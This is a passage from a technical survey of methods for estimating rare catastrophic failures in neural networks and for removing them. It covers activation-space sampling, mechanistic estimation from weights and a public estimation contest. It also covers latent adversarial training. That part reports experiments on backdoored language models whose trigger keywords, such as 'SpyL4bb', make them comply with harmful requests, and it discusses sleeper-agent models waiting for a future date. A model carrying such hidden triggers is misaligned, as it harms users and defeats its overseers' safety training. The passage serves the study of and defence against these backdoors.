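| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS clearly does best on the 1- and 4-layer models and does about as well as QLD on the 2-layer model. The near tie is due to one distribution, the hexadecimal strings. Without it, the averages on the 2-layer model would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. ITGIS and MHIS do badly because they often return zero, and their exact scores depend heavily on ε.

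At α = 2, QLD performs best on all three models. Raising α from 1.5 to 2 reduces the loss for an estimate 1,000 times too high from 59 to 6, but increases the loss for one 1,000 times too low from 59 to 992. A few severe underestimates are then enough to make the average loss large, and GA-AMLS makes more of them. QLD usually avoids them because it is biased upward, but on hexadecimal strings and the 2-layer model, its loss at α = 2 is about 14,600.

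Which method is better therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons and α between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm. By that standard, QLD would be the better choice for a safety audit, even though its estimates are less accurate on average.

But both methods do worse than a constant estimate that ignores the model. Every target token on the benchmark has a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so always answering 10⁻⁷ would never be off by more than a factor of 100. Its loss at α = 1.5 could not exceed 16.2, which is below every average in the table. At α = 2, always answering 10⁻⁵ would beat QLD on all three models. Wu and Hilton included a constant as a baseline, but Parulekar and Liu did not. A constant is no use in a real test, because it requires knowing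 the range in advance and gives likely and unlikely failures the same probability. Still, the comparison shows that the errors in the raw estimates are so large that ranking above the other methods is not evidence that a method gives a usable probability.

The reference probabilities are also uncertain. Their standard error is about 48% at 10⁻⁹, where the reference rests on roughly four hits, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, particularly on the 2-layer model. Its advantage is mainly on rarer tokens. For tokens with 50 to 200 hits (probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million), where the references are fairly reliable, GA-AMLS had the lower loss on all three models. For tokens with at least 2,000 hits, QLD had the lower loss on the 2-layer model (15 against 89) and the 4-layer model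 (10 against 31).

### Where the large errors come from

Random sampling explains little of the variation in error between tokens. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimate five times for each of 264 cases. Within each combination of model and distribution, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.3. The standard deviation of the error between tokens was much larger, at 0.7 to 3.1, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. Agreement between repeated runs of GA-AMLS is therefore almost no evidence that the estimate is accurate.

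The moves do not seem to be the problem either. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, an activation's score became nearly unrelated to its earlier values after about 9 to 13 of the 900 steps in a level.

The more likely cause is the shape of the fitted distribution. When Parulekar and Liu tuned the method, Gaussian fits had a median loss 5.12 times that of matching Student-t fits. They also tried different tails on 12 tokens from the hexadecimal distribution, using the 2-layer model. With three degrees of freedom, no estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with one at the default of five, six at ten, and 11 with a Gaussian. A Student-t distribution whose coordinates tend to take extreme values together also removed the one bad estimate at the default setting, which suggests that the independence assumption contributed to the error. The choice of distribution made little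 difference on English words and Python code.

This experiment is small, with one run per token, but it exposes a serious weakness. The tails strongly affect the estimate, but few sampled activations lie there to show their shape. Parulekar and Liu chose the Student-t distribution by testing on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are large enough to measure by direct counting. This is fair because a tester could do the same in practice, but it assumes that a shape that works for those tokens also works for failures thousands of times rarer. Even on the benchmark, where the failures are harmless tokens, the effect of the shape varied with the input distribution. The assumption could be much less reliable for a failure that depends on a hidden trigger.

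### Activations that no input produces

When splitting reaches the last threshold in input space, the tester has inputs on which the model fails, so Webb and colleagues could treat any estimate above zero as proof that a violation exists. In activation space, the tester gets only vectors that would make the model output the target, which perhaps no text produces.

Nearly every point that GA-AMLS visits is one that no text produces. Only finitely many texts exist up to a given length, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and a random move has essentially no chance of landing exactly on one. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a related result for steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. Under the paper's assumptions about the network, the probability that any prompt exactly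 reproduces a steered activation is zero. The theorem does not cover networks that round their numbers to low precision.

An estimator needs the fitted distribution to assign about the right probability to each region, not to match the true distribution exactly. For example, a bell curve is a good approximation to the number of heads in a thousand coin tosses, even though a value drawn from it is almost never a whole number. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to those of real prompts, and how far to trust GA-AMLS depends on the same question.

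If no input from D produces an activation near some part of the acceptance region, GA-AMLS still assigns probability to that part, which inflates its estimate. The Student-t density is above zero everywhere, so the method assigns some probability to any failure that any activation could cause, even if the model never fails on D. An estimate above zero is therefore no evidence that a failing input exists. The estimate can also be far too low if real inputs produce failing activations in a region where the fitted distribution has almost no probability.

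Sampled activations may not correspond to any input. Parulekar and Liu partly address this by fitting the distribution to activations from real inputs, so that the sampler tends to stay near them. This works best where there are many recorded activations. By the last few levels, the surviving samples have moved far from most of the data, and only the assumed shape of the tails determines which activations count as plausible. Parulekar and Liu call the problem a fundamental limitation of all activation-space methods, including QLD, whose recombined activations may not correspond to any input either.

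Even a perfect run of GA-AMLS would give only the probability of failure under the fitted distribution. The proof by Bréhier and colleagues that splitting is right on average applies to that probability, not to Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for inputs from D. Parulekar and Liu therefore present the result as an estimate, not a certified bound, and recommend checking it against real inputs. A bound would require a limit on how far the fitted distribution can be from the true one in the tails, which they don't have. They tested only single-token failures in models with one to four layers, so nobody knows whether the same Student-t shape would fit the activations of a large modern model.

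## Deducing the probability from the weights, layer by layer

QLD and GA-AMLS use recorded runs to learn how activations are distributed, and both are least reliable far from the recorded data. Mechanistic estimation needs no recorded runs because it deduces a network's average output from its weights and structure. It starts with an approximate description of the inputs, works out how each layer changes that description, and obtains the average from the resulting description of the output.

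Xu explains how this gives a probability of catastrophe. If the catastrophe detector C is also a neural network, then the model M followed by C is one larger network that outputs 1 for a catastrophic input and 0 for any other. Its average output over D is exactly Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]. Such a method needs a family of distributions that can describe the activations at each layer, and a rule for computing each layer's description from the previous one.

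The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how deduction differs from sampling. A rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimate would put it at only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the argument connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network always outputs 1, the center expects there to be a short explanation, but the mechanistic estimate can't use it until someone supplies it.

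### One unit by hand

Many networks apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, to each number in a layer. Suppose the input Z is a standard normal variable. The average output is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The average squared output is 0.5, half the average of Z², because ReLU sets the negative half of the inputs to zero. The variance of the output is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

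The simplest way to continue is to replace the output with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which discards the shape of the real distribution. The real output is exactly zero half the time and never negative, while the Gaussian is negative about a quarter of the time. The mismatch is worse in the upper tail, where the real output exceeds 3 with probability 1.35 in 1,000 and the Gaussian does so with probability 4.2 in a million, about 320 times too low.

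Later layers partly undo this distortion, because each unit adds up the outputs of many others and such sums tend toward a bell curve. The skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of a single ReLU output is 1.64. If a unit adds 256 independent outputs with equal weights, the skewness of the sum is only 0.10. The remaining skewness hardly affects an average, but it makes landing over four standard deviations above the mean more than twice as likely as under a bell curve, so an estimator of rare events has to keep some information about the distribution's shape.

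### Covariances, Hermite expansions and cumulants

The method also has to track how units depend on one another. By default, it uses the presumption of independence, treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason for dependence. In a small example from the Alignment Research Center, a circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. The bits in each pair are both 1 with probability 1/4, so presuming independence gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8 because both pairs contain x₂, and noticing this shared bit is a reason to revise the estimate.

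Covariance propagation records dependence between pairs of units. It describes each layer by a vector of means μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying the activations by a weight matrix W changes these to Wμ and WΣWᵀ, which is exact. The ReLU step is approximate. It treats the incoming values as jointly Gaussian and calculates the mean and variance of each output as in the example above. For the covariance between two different outputs, it uses a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials chosen to suit a Gaussian input. For ReLU and a standard normal z, the expansion begins

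ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

If two standard normal inputs have correlation ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is then

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + …

In a random network with 256 units per layer, the correlation between two different units is typically around 1/16. Keeping only the first term changes their covariance by only about 2%, and this error shrinks as the network gets wider. But a unit's correlation with itself is 1, so the first term alone would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the network would not reduce that error. This is why covariance propagation calculates the variances separately.

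The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, and the second-order ones are its covariances. The higher-order ones measure how the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The third cumulant of the ReLU output above is 0.326, and replacing the output with a Gaussian sets it to zero. Cumulant propagation also carries higher-order cumulants from layer to layer, including those that involve several units at once. The computation needed rises steeply with the order, because 256 units have 65,536 entries of second order, 17 million of third order and 4.3 billion of fourth order, although many are repeats.

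### Competing with sampling

Knowing a model's structure can save an enormous number of samples. The center imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶. If we know from studying the model that the conditions are independent, we can measure each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. The center estimates that this would take about 3 million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ for direct counting.

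Three million samples is a bare minimum. With a million samples for each condition, the chance of seeing all three conditions at least once is about one in four, and if any is missed, the estimated product is zero. Ten times as many samples would give the product a standard error of about 55% of its value, which is still remarkable for so rare an event. As with Hilton's three neurons, the hard part is finding the conditions and showing that they are independent.

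The center turned this idea into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For any architecture M, there should be a mechanistic estimator G that does at least as well as sampling in the same computing time, provided that it receives a short explanation π of how the network with weights θ works. The average of 1/ε² samples has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so the principle requires

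E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

E and Var stand for average and variance, M_θ includes the detector, and x is the random part of the input. G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and π may be about as long as the list of weights. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but treats avoiding random sampling as a rule of thumb.

The context c prevents π from simply containing the answer. Without it, π could be just the network's average output, and G could meet the error limit by copying that number, without any understanding of the network. The principle therefore divides the input into a context c and a random remainder x, fixes π before drawing c, and requires G to be accurate on average over random contexts. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average output, so π is too short to list them all.

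The center believes the principle because it thinks a large enough deviation from a naive estimate must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while the naive estimate is 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause might be that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case π can describe the resulting correlation. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Then π can list the ten bits, and G can try all the combinations. If G has time for only 512 of them, it will do just slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle only requires G to match sampling in general.

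But matching sampling is not enough for rare failures. An event with a tiny probability p has a variance of about p, so an estimator that always answers zero satisfies the formula whenever p is below ε². Sampling usually finds nothing in those cases either. The center's hope for such failures goes beyond the principle. It expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to greatly outperform sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

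### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that deduction can beat sampling. (Wilson Wu, the first author, is not the Gabriel Wu who developed QLD with Hilton.) A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, alternates weight matrices with a function such as ReLU that acts on each number separately. The paper studies MLPs with L hidden layers, n units in every layer, and random weights with mean zero and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs, using the weights of one particular network. The error is then averaged over many random networks.

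The algorithm starts from the exact cumulants of the input and carries all cumulants up to a chosen order K through the network. It computes the effect of each weight matrix exactly. At each activation function, it combines the function's Hermite coefficients with the cumulants of its inputs, leaving out the high-order terms. At the last layer, it returns the means.

Two refinements are essential. The algorithm gives special treatment to cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, for the reason that made the variance of 0.25 wrong above. When K is odd, it also keeps one number that summarizes such cumulants at the next order. With K = 1, this number is the sum of the variances. When Wu and colleagues removed both refinements, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider. With them, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so for K = 3, doubling the width makes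 it about eight times smaller.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm matches this, and that a version that stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows and that the activation function is a polynomial. For the faster version, it also assumes that ε² is at most about 1/n². The experiments use ReLU, which is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't cover them, though Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proof.

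They tested ReLU networks with 4 to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples to measure the true averages. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the fastest versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling at K = 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Cumulant propagation did poorly in narrow, deep networks, and tracking more cumulants could make it worse.

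Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of cumulant propagation grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling's error doesn't grow with depth, so sampling eventually does better if the network gets deeper without getting wider. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations, not running time. On actual hardware, cumulant propagation was still faster than sampling with two hidden layers but often slower in deeper networks, which Wu and colleagues attribute mostly to their unoptimized code.

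The rare-event experiments replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input is above 3. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, counting the threshold. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 took about as much compute as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, direct counting stops being useful at probabilities of around 2 in 10,000. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30% at around 2 in a million, and it outperformed every other method until the probability fell to around 2 in 100 million. At low enough probabilities, no method did much better than always answering zero.

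The other methods show where the gain came from. One fitted a Gaussian to sampled inputs to the threshold, much as GLD does with logits. Its accuracy hardly changed when the mean and variance came from cumulant propagation instead of samples, so most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant from samples helped, and deducing it from the weights helped more. This is encouraging for the problem of unknown tails, because here the weights gave more accurate information about the distribution's shape than the samples did. But the distribution was already close to Gaussian, and the event was one output passing a fixed threshold in a random network, which contains nothing resembling a deliberate failure.

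The estimate is differentiable with respect to the weights, so it can also serve as a training objective. Wu and colleagues trained an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They treated the two as a single network that receives the same input twice and used covariance propagation to estimate the mean squared difference between the outputs. The small network learned without processing any examples. It learned slightly less efficiently than a copy trained in the ordinary way on 36 random inputs per step, which used similar compute. This is possibly because random sampling errors partly cancel over many steps, while the errors of a deduced estimate can keep biasing the updates in the same direction.

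The experiment shows that such training is possible, but not that it makes failures rarer. Wu and colleagues argue that it could, because ordinary training may never sample a rare event with a very high loss, while an estimate deduced from the weights would still include that event's contribution to the average loss. Nobody has tested this on a network with a rare failure to remove.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

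The center then invited others to improve on the method in a public contest run with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU MLP and estimates the average activation of every unit. The contest ranks entries by their mean squared error at the final layer, with some credit for using less computation than allowed. The center hopes for programs that avoid sampling entirely, but the rules allow any method.

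AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the width at 256 and the depth at 32 layers, four times as deep as in the warm-up round. The budget of 272 billion operations was enough to run about 65,000 inputs through each network. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, was 1/8, compared with 1/64 for the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had comfortably beaten sampling. If their conjecture holds, the squared error for K = 3 would be about 500 times larger at 1/8 than at 1/64.

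AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that, as expected, the best Phase 1 methods were mostly variations of sampling. To give cumulant propagation a better chance, the organizers made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which brings L/n back to 1/64. The compute budget again allows about 65,000 runs. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, their K = 3 algorithm would need about four times that much compute, so entrants would need a more efficient version. Phase 2 submissions close on October 17, 2026, and the organizers had not announced final results for either phase by early October.

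*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), which an entrant compiled from published entries with the help of a language model, includes one team's measurements of the organizers' K = 3 method. The method's error grew by a factor of 3.1 at one doubling of depth, 7.9 at the next and 11.8 at the one after, and the method was unstable at 32 layers. Errors in the means accumulated from layer to layer. The census also reports that another entrant cut the squared error of covariance propagation about threefold by multiplying its result by 0.992. At this depth, the correction did as well as tracking third cumulants, with 1/500 of the computation. Nobody has derived 0.992 from theory.

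Some of the better entries used the weights to make sampling more efficient. One program deduced the average activations at layer 6, compared them with the averages in its sample, and used the difference to correct the sampled final output, which reduced the error by a factor of 2.39. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of input directions instead of random ones. Doubling the input to a network of this type doubles its output, so the program can average over input length exactly and only needs test inputs to cover the directions. The entry scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary sampling (lower is better). It still runs inputs through the network, so it doesn't answer the center's question.

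The census covers only what entrants chose to publish, and the highest-ranked entrants, whose errors were far smaller than any in the census, had published nothing when it appeared. The organizers' statement is therefore better evidence about what worked. The contest also scored estimates of average activations, not of rare-event probabilities, so its results don't show whether cumulant propagation keeps its advantage in the tail at this depth.

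### From random networks to trained ones

None of these results applies to a trained language model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts training with random weights, so an estimator that works at that point could in principle stay accurate if the information it uses were updated at each training step. That update would be the inductive step, and the center expects it to be much harder.

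Cumulant propagation starts from a Gaussian and adds only the lowest-order corrections. The higher orders are small when the weights are random, but training can make particular ones large. Suppose ten independent units each output 1 or −1, and training produces an eleventh unit that outputs their product. Any ten of these eleven units are independent, so the dependence first appears in a cumulant of order eleven. An algorithm that stops at order three or four would treat all eleven units as independent. At width 256, a full table of order-eleven cumulants would have about 3 × 10²⁶ entries.

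The center therefore wants to give the estimator advice about which higher-order cumulants to track. The advice might be a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. In 2025 the center made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. For these networks, the advice consists of Hermite coefficients of the function the network computes, and the center believes it can learn them during training. It still needs a way to sum an infinite series built from these coefficients quickly enough to compete with sampling. Even a full solution would cover only a narrow class of networks.

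An explanation has to be found to be useful, but the matching sampling principle only claims that one exists. The center has a stronger version in which a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the network learns, taking about as long as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training, an increase the center considers small if it avoids a catastrophe. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the estimator has to use it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the general conjecture is bold. It implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

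Language models also contain attention, which combines information from different tokens. The published method handles activation functions that act on one number at a time. Attention multiplies activations together, and the weight it gives each token depends on all the others. The center lists random transformers as an open question. It expects recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, to be much harder than MLPs.

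Another obstacle is that the random-network results assume Gaussian inputs, which real text does not resemble. One could use a generative model to turn Gaussian noise into realistic inputs and analyze the two networks as one, but the generative model is itself a trained network. Wu and colleagues list the case where one can only sample from the input distribution as a separate open problem.

### What a layer-by-layer description loses

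Xu considers the layer-by-layer approach flawed even apart from these gaps. One problem is that it discards how each number was computed. Suppose h is a complicated function that returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The first layer of a network calculates h(x) and passes it on along with x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree and 0 otherwise. They always agree, so the average output is 1. But a simple description of the first layer can't capture the relation between x and h(x), so the approach models the stored value as a coin flip independent of x and estimates the average output as 0.5. If the network failed only when the values differed, the estimated probability of failure would also be 0.5, although the true probability is 0.

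A better method would account for the fact that both layers perform the same calculation, which requires describing all the layers together. But a joint description may include combinations of activations that no input produces. Suppose a model checks its own activations for consistency and behaves differently if the check fails. The check always passes on real inputs but sometimes fails in the description, so the estimate could have little to do with the model's actual behavior.

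Xu shows that excluding all such combinations doesn't work either. A description that contains only activations from real inputs amounts to a distribution over inputs, so its estimate is the exact failure rate on those inputs, which is zero unless the network fails on at least one of them. Suppose a function is equally likely to return 0 on all N inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them, and the two cases are computationally hard to tell apart. The reasonable estimate of the function's average is 1/(2N). But the restricted method would give zero unless it had found the input that returns 1. Red-teaming has the same limitation, which mechanistic estimation is supposed to avoid.

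Xu suggests describing the activations by a list of properties, such as averages of their powers and products, without requiring that any actual distribution have all of them. Cumulant propagation already does this partly, since its shortened list of cumulants need not match any actual distribution. But it works one layer at a time, so it can still lose the connection between the two calculations of h(x).

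Interpretability researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to describe activations by meaningful features instead of individual units. This small network learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It learns the dictionary from recorded activations, so if none of them come from catastrophic inputs, the dictionary may have no entry for whatever distinguishes such inputs. An estimate based on the dictionary would then miss them.

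The center has proposed a variant that learns from a calculated distribution instead of recorded activations. It models each layer's activations as a sum of features with independent strengths, calculates the resulting distribution at the next layer, and chooses new features to fit that distribution. The calculated distribution can include events far too rare to sample. But the measure of fit is still an average, so a feature that matters on one input in a trillion contributes almost nothing to it. Xu's example is a "lethality" feature, which could be very informative about the probability of catastrophe but nearly useless for describing ordinary activations. The variant would need a measure of fit that gives more weight to differences that affect the probability of catastrophe, and Xu lists finding one as a major open question.

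## Training against perturbed activations

A developer who cannot estimate how often a model fails can still try to make failures rarer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) might do this even for failures that no red team could trigger, because it trains the model against changes to its activations without requiring anyone to find inputs that cause those changes.

Training against perturbed activations goes back to a proposal called relaxed adversarial training. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) deals with models that do well in training but still behave unacceptably on some input in deployment. Paul Christiano had proposed training such a model against an adversary that searches for those inputs. Because that search may be too hard, he relaxed the task so that the adversary only has to give a condition that narrows down the possible inputs. For Hilton's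 model that waits for 2032, an adversary may be unable to write convincing news from that year, but it can easily specify "any input from 2032 or later". Similarly, a perturbed activation specifies what the network has computed by a certain layer without specifying the text that led there.

Researchers have perturbed the activations of image classifiers since at least 2018, mainly to make the classifiers resist small changes to pixels. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the method against failures the developer has not identified. They credit Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for earlier posts on the idea.

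### The inner and outer problems

LAT splits the network at some layer. The first part, f, turns an input xᵢ into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. A loss L measures how far the output is from the desired output yᵢ. LAT then looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δᵢ is a vector added to the activations for input xᵢ, and ε limits its length. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula but adds the perturbation to the input, giving f(xᵢ + δᵢ).

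Neither problem has an exact solution for a realistic network, so the trainer alternates between them. The inner step calculates how the loss changes with δᵢ, moves δᵢ in the direction that raises the loss, and shortens it whenever it is longer than ε. After several moves, the outer step holds δᵢ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

For example, suppose the model fails when a weighted sum of its activations, w·v, exceeds a threshold c. The most harmful perturbation of length ε points along w and raises the sum by ε‖w‖. The outer step must therefore bring w·v below c − ε‖w‖ on every training example, so that v is at least ε away from the nearest failing point. In a real network this margin is less certain, because the inner step may not find the most harmful perturbation.

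The formula above describes untargeted LAT, in which the inner step pushes the model away from the desired output in whatever direction raises the loss most. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) uses a targeted version. Its inner step looks for the δᵢ that makes a particular harmful response ỹᵢ most likely, by minimizing L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ). The outer step still trains the model to give the harmless response yᵢ. This requires examples of harmful responses, but not of the inputs that trigger them. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

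Casper and colleagues choose to perturb hidden layers because they hypothesize that later layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than the input does, so a small change there could trigger a failure that would otherwise take a very unusual input. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the same rationale, but claims only that such perturbations can potentially activate hidden failures. In practice, researchers choose the layer by trial. Casper and colleagues settled on fairly early layers in language models, such as layer 4 of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own perturbation limit, and they perturbed only the prompt positions.

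Casper and colleagues chose the perturbation size, ε, by trying several values. A perturbation that is too small may not reach the hidden failure, while one that is too large may produce activations that no longer resemble anything the network computes. They reduced the second risk by clipping perturbed activations to the range of values in the unperturbed batch, but they acknowledge that ε is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

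The size of a perturbation is measured on an arbitrary scale. In a network with ReLU units, you can multiply a layer's activations by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing any output. A perturbation of the same size then has a tenth of the effect. Casper and colleagues tried adjusting for the different ranges of individual neurons, but this made no clear difference to their results.

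### Removing planted backdoors

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on failures with a known trigger by training models on poisoned data to plant backdoors. They then continued training on clean data, without the triggers, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations of the same size as LAT's. For each method, they tried several perturbation sizes and compared the best trade-offs between performance on clean data and resistance to the backdoors.

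LAT did best on images, where the model was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with eight backdoors. Four responded to a patch pasted into the image and four to a natural feature that some images already contained. LAT improved the trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for the patches, but only 1.5% more for the natural features. A condition such as "the year is 2032" is arguably more like a natural feature than a pasted patch, so the 1.5% figure is more relevant here.

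The results for text were weaker. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT improved backdoor removal by 1.0% more than adversarial training did. Casper and colleagues also planted eight keyword backdoors in the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, using two different datasets. LAT removed the backdoors better on one dataset and adversarial training removed them better on the other, although the triggers were the same. With some settings, all three methods made a backdoor stronger. The clean data did not contain the triggers, so a developer who did not know them could not have noticed this.

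Sheshadri and colleagues had much clearer success with targeted LAT. They took five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. The models normally gave harmless answers, but a keyword in the prompt made them comply with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another, and then with DPO combined with LAT. The perturbations made the model prefer the harmful response, and training taught it to prefer the harmless one anyway.

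A reward model trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones scored the responses. The table gives the average score for four of the five models when the trigger is present. Higher scores mean safer responses. The last column shows the results when the training prompts also contained a red team's guesses at the triggers.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and guessed triggers |
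|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

In the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO strengthened the backdoor. The average score with the trigger was −12.7 after DPO, and adding guessed triggers did not help. When Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT as well as the guessed triggers, the score rose to 2.4. LAT only slightly reduced general ability, with models scoring less than one percentage point lower on a broad knowledge test than those trained with DPO alone.

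Sheshadri and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to show that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a backdoor survives safety training, as they suggest. They knew what kind of harm the backdoors caused, the triggers were short keywords, and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The triggers also still had some effect after DPO with LAT. The models with the last three backdoors in the table scored between 3.9 and 4.0 without the triggers, but between 0.0 and 2.8 with them. An average score over test prompts also can't reveal a failure that remains on one prompt in a million.

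Another of their experiments suggests that LAT partly suppresses unwanted behavior instead of removing it. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks, then retrained them up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind harmful behavior.

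### Reconstructing a trigger's effect

LAT calculates a separate perturbation for every training example. But a trigger tends to change the activations in a similar way across inputs, so a defender might look for one perturbation that works on all of them. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers with a backdoor that makes them assign any image carrying the trigger to one particular class.

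For each class k, they calculate the shortest vector s that, when added to the final activation of every clean image in a reference set, makes the classifier choose k. If vᵢ is the activation for image i and wⱼ holds the weights for class j, the problem is

minimize ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(s + vᵢ) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

This resembles QLD's search for the shortest accepting vector, except that a single shift has to work for all the images. Because the last step of the network is linear, the problem is convex, and standard software can find the best solution when one exists. The inner step of LAT is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

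Training a backdoor into a classifier pulls the boundary of the target class toward the clean images, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the length of each class's shift was from the average over all classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, the backdoored class was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average, depending on the attack. No other class in these models was more than 0.55 below. In a model without a backdoor, the shortest shift was 1.48 below, so a cutoff of 2 picked out only the backdoored classes. Iwahana and colleagues then trained the classifier to recognize each image correctly even when the suspicious shift was added to the image's activation.

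Across six types of attack on CIFAR-10, this cut the average rate at which the trigger worked from 99.7% to 2.4%, though one attack still succeeded on 10.9% of images with the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. Two existing defenses reduced the trigger's average success rate slightly further, to 2.0% and 1.1%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the new method had the best combined score for removing backdoors and preserving accuracy.

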